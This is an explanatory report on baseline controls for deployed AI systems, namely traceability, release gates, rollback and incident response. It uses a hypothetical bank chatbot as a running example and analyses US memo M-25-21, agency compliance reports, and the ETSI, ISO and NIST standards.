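# Minimum Mandatory Controls for Deployed AI Systems: Traceability, Release Gates and Incident Response

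## What a deployed AI system consists of and what a control does

Minimum mandatory controls for deployed AI systems are the safeguards an organisation must have in place when it uses artificial intelligence. They include records for reconstructing what the system did, tests that a change must pass before it reaches users, and arrangements for stopping, undoing and explaining a failure. Some come from law and others from technical standards, and they vary considerably in how binding they are. Most have older counterparts in software engineering, but those methods work less well for AI systems, partly because of what the systems consist of.

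A deployed AI system is a model together with its data, prompts, settings and tools, and the software through which people use it. When something goes wrong, these other parts matter as much as the model.

### A mortgage chatbot and its parts

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical but ordinary case in which a retail bank puts a chatbot on its website and app to answer mortgage questions. The chatbot explains products, estimates what a customer can afford and passes people on to staff, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank chose a supplier's language model and adapted it. Months after launch, a customer who followed the chatbot's guidance learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income and risk profile, and the bank has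 to find out what happened. This report also assumes that the supplier runs the model on its own servers and that the bank sends it each question through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

Suppose a customer asks whether they can afford a particular flat. The bank's software first places the question after the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about tone, scope and what the chatbot must not do. It then searches a retrieval index, a store of the bank's policies and product documents, and adds the passages that seem relevant. It sends the whole text to the supplier, whose serving software runs it through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. The bank has changed the supplier's original weights by training the model further on fine-tuning data, which consists of old customer-service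 transcripts and the bank's own mortgage policies. Sampling settings determine how long and how varied the reply can be. The model can also call tools, such as a look-up of today's rates or an affordability calculator, and filters block unacceptable content before the customer sees it.

The chatbot's configuration is everything in that list, apart from the weights, that shapes its behaviour. Real applications are often more complex. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes how a single question can go through separate model calls to run a safety check, classify the request, rewrite it, answer it and format the output. A new model means testing each of those calls again.

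### Small changes, different answers

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the problem to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after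 releasing it.

Serving software can do similar damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure bugs alone degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine load-balancing change, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Unlike the 2026 faults, these bugs affected customers using the API, so a bank like the one in the example could have received worse answers without changing anything in its own system.

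Replacing the model itself causes subtler problems. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Results for database and login code were stable across models, but results for tasks that required a strict output format were not. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra fields. The study ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web page, so it illustrates this kind of failure but does not show how often it happens. If the bank's website expects a monthly payment in a certain field, an answer in the wrong format will break the page even if it is better written.

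### Changes that the bank does not make

Suppliers often change their systems, sometimes without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented a name that a customer could pin to one fixed snapshot. Other names are aliases, which stay the same while the model behind them changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" alias covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new snapshot in October 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models for production use instead.

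Pinning a snapshot helps, but it leaves the supplier free to change filters, routing and other software around the weights. It also requires the customer to trust the supplier. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation.

The bank has some choice over when its model changes, but it can't stay on one version forever. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft lets customers choose whether a deployment moves to each new default version automatically, moves only when its current version expires, or never moves by itself. Under the last policy, the deployment stops working once the model retires. Microsoft notifies customers of coming retirements, and OpenAI advises running representative requests against the old and new models before switching.

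To detect unannounced changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. They flagged a change only when the shift was at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. The bank should not take 0.86 as the rate for its proprietary model, because 34 of the 37 suspected changes involved models whose weights are public, but the figure does show that such changes are common enough to plan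 for.

### Same question, different answer

Even if nobody changes anything, the chatbot can answer the same question in two ways. Part of this is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, by convention, it always picks the top-scoring token, which should remove the randomness.

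In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

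The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

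Besides batching, reusing stored results can make the same request produce different answers. Serving software normally does this to avoid processing the same text again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 multi-step tasks, sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. When everything was computed afresh, repeated runs matched to the last token in all ten configurations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, reuse changed the course of 37.4% of tasks, and of 82.5% when the weights were compressed to four bits. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An average score would therefore not reveal these changes, which is a problem for a bank handling one customer's complaint.

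*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tests tasks closer to the bank's own business, namely questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output in every run, while a 120-billion-parameter model did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better. Sixteen runs per condition and a single model of the largest size are weak evidence for that, particularly as both work at IBM and one of the two consistent models is IBM's. Their finding about tasks looks more useful. With a little randomness added, database queries stayed stable while answers built on retrieved documents varied.

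Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, removes only the variation that comes from sampling. Removing the numerical differences requires changes to the serving system, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) shows. So the bank cannot settle the customer's complaint by typing the question in again. It needs a record of the answer the chatbot gave at the time, and it needs to run each test question more than once before any release.

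### Where version control stops

Programmers track changes with version control. A system such as Git stores every past version of a program's files, along with who changed them and when, and can restore any of them. This works well for the chatbot's system prompt, sampling settings, tool definitions and the bank's filter rules, which are all short texts. The fine-tuning transcripts and the retrieval index are larger, and the index changes whenever the bank updates a product, so they need versions of their own. The supplier's weights and serving software never enter the bank's files. With an ordinary software library, a team picks a version, tests it and adopts it. Chishti and colleagues point out that this does not work for a hosted model, because its behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

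Even with better storage, comparing two versions of a prompt shows which words changed but not what the new words will do. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Application Operations* that organisations can usually predict what they will get from a conventional project once they have specified the requirements, whereas they have to find out by trial whether machine learning works. Anthropic's length limit looked harmless, and a reviewer would have learned little from reading it. The bank therefore needs tests alongside its version history, and records that link all the parts in use when each answer was produced.

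### Who can see and change what

The supplier in the example is a provider because it develops an AI model and supplies it under its own name. The bank is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, a company that operates an AI system can be a deployer under the EU's AI Act, and also a provider if it changes the system. A bank that fine-tunes a model and launches the result as its own chatbot should at least check whether it is also a provider, since the two roles carry different legal duties.

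With the supplier hosting the model, the division of sight and power looks roughly like this:

| Part | Supplier (provider of the model) | Bank (deployer of the chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sees and changes them | Sees a version name; can order fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning data | Receives a copy for training | Sees and changes it |
| System prompt | Receives it with each request | Sees and changes its own text |
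| Sampling settings | Sets defaults and limits | Chooses values within them |
| Retrieval index | Receives only the passages sent | Sees and changes it |
| Tools | Receives descriptions and results | Sees and changes them |
| Filters | Runs its own, often out of the bank's sight | Runs its own on top |
| Serving software | Sees and changes it | Sees only its effects |

A cloud company may sit between the two. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure switches on a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on where the bank buys it. Ojewale and colleagues observe that no single organisation controls the full lifecycle of a language model. In the bank's inquiry, only the bank can find an out-of-date eligibility rule in the index, and only the supplier can find a routing fault.

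### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure, and that someone can verify is in place. For example, a setting in the release software that rejects any new system prompt without a second person's approval is a control, because an auditor can inspect the setting and try to bypass it. A team's resolve to be careful with the system prompt does not qualify, since no one can verify it in this way.

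Preventive controls act before a failure. The bank might let the chatbot read the product catalogue but give it no way to change a rate or submit a loan application. An instruction in the system prompt not to change rates would be weaker. Staff can check that the instruction is there, but because the model's outputs vary so much, staff cannot be sure that it will follow the instruction every time.

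Detective controls reveal a failure that has already begun. For example, a script could ask the chatbot the same fifty mortgage questions every night and alert staff when a quoted rate differs from the catalogue. Corrective controls limit the damage and restore service, such as a switch that returns the chatbot to its previous configuration.

Deployed AI systems also need controls that detect and correct failures, because prevention can miss them. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. User reports helped reveal it, and the company then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

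### One change from start to finish

Suppose the bank's engineers add a line to the chatbot's system prompt asking for shorter answers. A release gate blocks the new prompt until someone with the authority to reject it has assessed the test results. Once the prompt is live for a small share of customers, monitoring compares the chatbot's answers, and the complaints about them, with those from before the change. On the third day, complaints show that affordability estimates no longer include the warning about irregular income. The bank does not yet know the cause, but as containment it turns off the estimates and sends those customers to loan officers. Rollback then restores the earlier prompt, along with the settings and data the bank had tested it with. Root-cause analysis finds that the request for shorter answers led the chatbot to omit the warning, and that the test questions included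 no customer with irregular income.

Real changes are less orderly. Anthropic usually releases changes to small "canary" groups of users first, yet the faulty setting that caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters went live on August 25, 2025 and stayed live until the company rolled it back on September 2. In response to a separate compiler bug from the same week, its engineers also rolled back a model on which they had been unable to reproduce the fault.

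## What makes a control minimum and mandatory

A bank could adopt all of these controls simply because its engineers think they are sensible. They become minimum mandatory controls when someone with authority over the bank requires them for every system of a certain kind. Rules that look similar can still require very different things, depending on how they treat "minimum" and "mandatory".

### Minimum: which systems, and how much

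A minimum control is one that every system within a stated scope must have, whatever else its owner adds. The scope might be every chatbot a bank runs, or only the systems that affect who gets a loan. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies many of its requirements only to high-risk systems.

A minimum control also needs to specify how thorough it must be. If a rule says only "test before release", one engineer can satisfy it by typing in fifty questions in an afternoon. A more thorough test would run several thousand questions repeatedly and report separate results for customers with irregular incomes.

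Rule-makers usually leave some of what a control requires to judgement, with words such as "appropriate" or "where feasible". They often have to, because no single list of tests would suit both a mortgage chatbot and a system that helps doctors read breast scans. But whatever a rule leaves to judgement is not part of the fixed minimum, so two organisations can both comply while one does far less than the other. For those parts of the rule, an auditor can check little more than whether someone made a judgement and recorded the reasons.

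### Mandatory: wording, exits and consequences

Technical standards, including ETSI's, use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, which an organisation can decline and still meet the standard. US government memoranda often use "must" instead of "shall". These verbs show what an organisation has to do to comply with the document, but whether it has to comply at all depends on a law, a contract or an order from someone with authority over it.

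Most rules also allow exceptions. An exemption excludes a whole class of systems from the rule in advance. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed without a required control in a particular case, so someone has to request it, give reasons and sign. If anyone can get a waiver just by asking, the control is in practice only recommended.

An organisation that fails to apply a control might face a fine, an order to switch the system off, a lost contract, bad publicity or no consequence at all. A control is fully mandatory if the rule uses "shall" or "must", no exemption covers the system, nobody has waived the control, and the organisation faces a consequence for going without it. Many controls that people call mandatory meet only some of these conditions.

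### Baselines, good practice, codes and certificates

Suppose the bank's engineers run every test question five times because experienced colleagues elsewhere advise it. That is good practice, and they break no rule if they stop. If the bank signs an industry code promising to do it, breaking that public promise is embarrassing, but the bank chose to sign and can usually withdraw. If a regulator requires every lender to test its chatbot this way, the repeated testing is part of a baseline.

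A certificate records an assessor's finding that the bank's system met a set of requirements on the day it was examined. It is therefore only as good as those requirements, and it quickly goes out of date when a supplier can change the model or its serving software without telling the bank. A requirement can also move from one of these categories to another. For instance, a large customer might write a voluntary code into its contracts, and its suppliers would then have to comply or lose the business.

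### M-25-21 and its scope

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the safeguards US federal agencies must have before relying on AI for important decisions. The memorandum, usually known as M-25-21, is dated April 3, 2025. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum is a good test of the definitions because it calls its practices "minimum", says agencies "must" follow them, and gave agencies a year to comply, so readers can compare what it required with what agencies did.

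The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
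- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

Vought also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and the detection of fraud against government services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

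Whether a system falls into the category depends mainly on the words "principal basis". If the mortgage chatbot belonged to a federal housing agency, its affordability estimates would bear on access to credit, but loan officers would still make the decisions. Human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the category, so the chatbot's classification would depend on whether the officers worked out affordability for themselves or mostly relied on its figure.

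### The seven practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan for risks; without access to the model, query it or have the vendor run the agency's test data | Number of tests and pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Document purpose, data quality, likely effects, costs and plans for reassessment; include an independent internal review and the signature of whoever accepts the risk | Updates "as appropriate" |
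| Ongoing monitoring | Look for adverse effects and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Testing and human review "where feasible"; traceability "where possible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, intervention and accountability, and a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
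| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment is the most clear-cut control because it requires a review by someone outside the development team and a signature, both of which are easy to confirm. Testing is much looser because the practice itself sets no pass mark, although Vought elsewhere tells agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate.

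The fail-safe clause used to be stricter. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the Biden-era memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, required agencies to have a fail-safe when an AI decision could significantly affect someone's rights or safety and a human could not practicably step in at once. Vought's M-25-21 requires one only when the fail-safe itself is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices.

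None of the seven practices requires rollback or root-cause analysis. An agency must mitigate the problems its monitoring finds, but it could do that by switching the system off, even if it can't restore an earlier version and never learns what went wrong. M-25-21 requires much more before release than after a failure.

### The deadline and the exits

Agencies had 365 days to document the practices for their high-impact uses, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. That consequence is severe on paper, but there is no fine, and OMB checks compliance mainly by asking agencies for reports. Under a footnote, the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system gains no new ground for a lawsuit. The memorandum is also easier to undo than a statute. Vought rescinded Young's memorandum in a single sentence, and the next director could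 rescind Vought's the same way.

Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration", a phrase Vought does not define further. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, people must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement only by finding in writing, after a risk assessment of the specific system, that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must recertify it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

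Deciding that a system is not high-impact takes less work than granting a waiver. The agency must also publish a summary of this decision if the use is in a presumed category, but a lower-ranking official can make it, and it exempts the system from all seven practices, whereas a waiver covers only those it names. An agency that has difficulty meeting the practices therefore has good reason to reclassify a system rather than ask for a waiver.

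### April 3, 2026

FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline for managing AI risk (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them, which took them outside the requirements. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

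Agencies' published inventories did not always match what they told FedScoop. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of the two high-impact uses it listed.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use had yet to meet all the requirements. Some of these changes may be correct. A general office assistant need not be the principal basis for any decision, and an agency that labelled one high-impact out of caution can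 reasonably reconsider. But the timing looks convenient, and the Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not respond. Homeland Security was more than 50 days into a partial government shutdown. It was using one of the most controversial systems in the government, Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The General Services Administration published an inventory but left out risk levels, so readers cannot tell which of its uses needed the practices.

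Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop described excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department had already classed that tool as not high-impact, so it presumably needed no waiver.

April 2026 was also the second deadline for much of this work. Young had required similar practices by December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed the new date.

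### What counts as a principal basis

OMB had not replaced M-25-21 by late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued its own reading of the memorandum's high-impact standard. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM said agencies were interpreting the standard too cautiously and missing chances to use AI in hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) listed four uses that the office considers generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before an offer, and analysing completed hiring rounds. He added that these classifications were not official OMB determinations and that M-25-21 prevails in any conflict.

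Supporting the evaluation of applicants includes screening résumés, which is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Kupor argues that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the application and justifies the decision from the documents. If officials in practice only sign off on the AI's output, or record a rationale that merely restates it, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

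This test is sensible, and stricter than asking only whether a human was involved. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance a generally positive step, but objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the minimum practices. In practice, an agency can find out whether busy officials really review the files only by monitoring the officials, and monitoring is one of the practices that the classification removes. Kupor partly addresses this by asking for sampling and quality checks on screening tools.

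### Two watchdog reports

In September 2026, inspectors found the tax service and the Small Business Administration well short of the requirements. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that Treasury's inspector general for tax administration looked at five AI uses at the tax service and found that only one had documents setting out how staff had tested it. Managers said that staff had checked the data and agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority. The tax service promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses as of November 2026, seven months after the deadline, which suggests that some were still running without them.

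Outsiders could not easily have found this out. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, 65 of the tax service's 126 active AI uses in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

The Small Business Administration had not got as far as documenting tests. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also disagreed with managers' view that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. Fraud detection is on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so M-25-21 required a written explanation to the chief AI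 officer for treating the pilot as not high-impact.

The same agency had also neglected a duty with firmer legal backing. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, according to an earlier FedScoop article. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 through 2024 and its first in March 2026. A statutory duty does not help much if an agency faces no consequences for ignoring it.

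### The case for a fixed minimum

Given this record, one might ask why anyone should bother with fixed minimums instead of letting each organisation decide what its systems need. The argument for them has five premises:

1. When some AI systems fail, the harm falls mainly on people who did not choose the system and cannot inspect it.
2. The organisation running the system pays the full cost of controls but suffers only part of the harm, so it will tend to do too little.
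3. A few controls help with almost any failure, including failures that nobody foresaw.
4. Outsiders can check a fixed list more easily than an organisation's own judgement of what is enough.
5. Within a well-chosen scope, the controls cost less than the harm they prevent.

If all five hold, a rule should require those controls for every system in scope, even if the organisation running it thinks they are unnecessary.

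The first premise is hard to dispute when someone's benefits depend on an algorithm. The second fits a company better than a government agency, which has no profits to protect. The problem at the tax service seems to have been neglect, but a deadline is a reasonable remedy for that too. The third depends on which controls are on the list, and M-25-21 omits the ability to restore an earlier version, which is useful in many kinds of failure. The tax service is good evidence for the fourth. Its managers may well have checked the data carefully, but inspectors could not confirm this in four cases out of five.

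The fifth premise has the least support. FedScoop and the inspectors established which practices agencies had documented, but nobody has measured how much harm those practices prevented. This gap is a good argument for a narrower scope or cheaper controls. It is a weaker argument for having no minimum at all, because a record of tests costs little and a person wrongly refused a benefit can lose their home.

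### Four objections

One objection to a mandatory list is that organisations will do what is on it and stop. Young's memo tried to prevent this by requiring agencies to identify further risks specific to each use and address them as appropriate. Vought's M-25-21 only encourages this, so an agency can now stop at the list and still comply. But a mandatory list can include a duty to look beyond it, as Young's did. Many organisations are also doing far less than such a list would require, so it would not hold them back. The Small Business Administration, for example, was not going to build an elaborate safety programme if M-25-21 had never been issued.

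One objection to mandatory controls is that paperwork replaces safety. Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of 90 systems, but that doesn't show that the breast-exam tool works. The objection is right about many controls as people write them, and the remedy is to require things that an auditor can test. Triggering a fail-safe to see whether the system stops is far better than reading a paragraph about it. Paperwork is still useful, though. NASA's own inventory showed that its independent review was unfinished, while its spokesperson's assurance would have suggested the opposite.

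**Mandatory controls burden small organisations more.** Writing a test plan takes about as long for a system with a hundred users as for one with a million, so a small organisation spends more time per user. Large organisations object too. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, who argues that government no longer has the staff to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously.

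Part of the cost is avoidable. Vought lets agencies extend an existing appeals process to AI decisions and have vendors run their test data, and an agency with one high-impact use, such as NASA, has to do all this only once. Human oversight, however, costs money for as long as the system runs. Rojas's substitutes may be adequate for routine IT work, but an organisation probably cannot afford a system used for decisions about someone's benefits or job unless it can also pay someone to check it.

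**Classification becomes a way to avoid the controls.** If the controls apply only to high-impact systems, the easiest way to comply is to classify no systems as high-impact. The federal record supports this objection more than the other three. The Energy Department and the EPA relabelled systems around the deadline, Kupor's memo gives agencies a documented way to avoid the high-impact label in hiring, and the Small Business Administration declined to classify a fraud detector as high-impact.

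Dropping the categories would be worse, because the full set of practices would then apply even to spelling checkers. It would be better to make relabelling as demanding as getting a waiver, by requiring a named senior official, published reasons and an expiry date. Someone outside the organisation also needs the power to overrule the label. The Small Business Administration's inspector general openly disputed the agency's classification, but could only recommend a better process for future classifications.

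## Baseline controls in technical standards

M-25-21 applies only to US federal agencies. A bank deciding which controls its chatbot needs is more likely to start with a technical standard, a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements that organisations can adopt and assessors can check. ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write formal standards through committees. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, and the Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association. The four bodies' AI documents cover many of the same topics but differ in how strictly they require each control.

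### How a standard comes to bind

A technical standard has no force on its own. A bank can write one into its contract with a model supplier, which then breaches the contract if it falls short. A government can make compliance a condition of bidding for its work. Certification works less directly, because customers start to avoid organisations without a certificate. A law can also require compliance with a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that follow certain standards are instead presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duties.

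ETSI's standard on AI security, EN 304 223, has official status across Europe, but companies do not have to follow it. ETSI adopted it on December 8, 2025, and required national standards bodies to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by September 30, 2026.

The standard can also spread from a company to its suppliers. An organisation that follows it must carry out due diligence on any outside provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. It should also ensure that its cloud contracts support compliance. These last two clauses are only recommendations, so a supplier with enough bargaining power can refuse them and its customer will still comply with the standard.

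### EN 304 223 and its requirements

EN 304 223 has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions that use "shall" or "should", and most specify who has to act. A "developer" creates or adapts a model or system, and a "system operator" embeds it in its own infrastructure or maintains it. The mortgage bank is both, because it fine-tuned its supplier's model. If it had bought a finished chatbot, it would be only an operator, and its vendor would carry several of the duties below.

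As a developer, the bank must keep an audit trail that covers the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts (provision 5.1.2-3). It must keep an inventory of its assets and their dependencies, with tools for version control. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must do so before deployment. Both must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Once the chatbot is live, the operator must log system and user actions. Developers and operators must also "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5).

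The list is respectable, but it mainly addresses attacks. The required pre-release test is part of a security assessment, and disaster recovery plans must account for attacks aimed at AI systems. Nobody had attacked the bank's chatbot when it stopped warning customers about irregular income, and it could have passed every security test on the morning of the release. One provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand "AI system failure" as well as attacks, but it does not define failure.

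### What "should" does to rollback

Three provisions that bear directly on rollback are only recommendations:

- Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration (5.2.4-3).
- Operators should ensure that they can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1).
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests (5.4.1-2).

Suppose the bank obeys every "shall" and ignores every "should", and its request for shorter answers then goes wrong. Its tested recovery plan, which is to switch the chatbot off and send everyone to loan officers, is compliant. But the bank may be unable to restore the previous version, because it may have no log showing which prompt was live before the complaints began, or the model that prompt ran on may have been retired. If the supplier made a major update in the meantime, the developer may never have tested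 the updated system as thoroughly as a new one.

The required version control narrows this gap if the bank counts prompts among its assets. The audit trail also narrows it, since "lifecycle management" of prompts could easily include changes to them. But that reading would make the separate recommendation to log prompt changes redundant, and an organisation that wants to do less will use this to argue against it. ETSI's companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would be the natural place to settle the question.

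ETSI does not explain why it uses "should" here instead of making this a requirement. A likely reason is that operators cannot restore a hosted model that its supplier has withdrawn, and a requirement that many operators cannot meet would soon need many exceptions. Even so, ETSI could have required operators to be able to restore the parts they control, as the bank could by keeping its old prompts, settings and retrieval index.

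### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. A bank's certificate under the standard therefore covers how the bank manages AI in general, and is weak evidence about any particular chatbot it deploys.

The controls are in the standard's Annex A. They use "shall", while the Annex B guidance on implementing them mostly uses "should", according to *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides. The lifecycle controls cover requirements, design, validation, deployment, monitoring, documentation and event logging, but leave many details undefined.

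"Shall" is also weaker in ISO 42001 than in EN 304 223, because organisations choose which controls apply to them. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* lists 38 controls and explains that an organisation identifies its risks, selects controls to match, and uses a Statement of Applicability to justify any it leaves out. These exclusions resemble M-25-21's waivers, except that the organisation approves its own exclusions and an assessor reviews the reasoning. Anyone relying on a certificate should also ask to see the statement.

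The same clause can also require different work from different organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that AI providers and users both have to assess risks, but that a provider's assessment focuses on the system itself, including where its training data came from and whether its behaviour drifts.

Organisations cannot exclude the standard's main clauses, which follow the pattern of ISO's other management standards. One of these clauses requires an organisation to determine the cause and take corrective action when it fails to meet a requirement. This is close to mandatory root-cause analysis, but it applies to a bad answer from the chatbot only if the answer breaches a requirement the bank has set or accepted.

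### NIST's framework and its companions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is entirely voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists desirable outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The outcomes include an inventory of AI systems, an early decision on whether to proceed, tests in conditions similar to real use, monitoring in production and the ability to fail safely. Organisations may choose the outcomes that suit their resources.

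Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces part of the framework's manage function, which includes mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. These mechanisms amount to containment. Superseding a system might mean restoring its previous version, but the framework does not mention rollback. NIST is now revising the framework.

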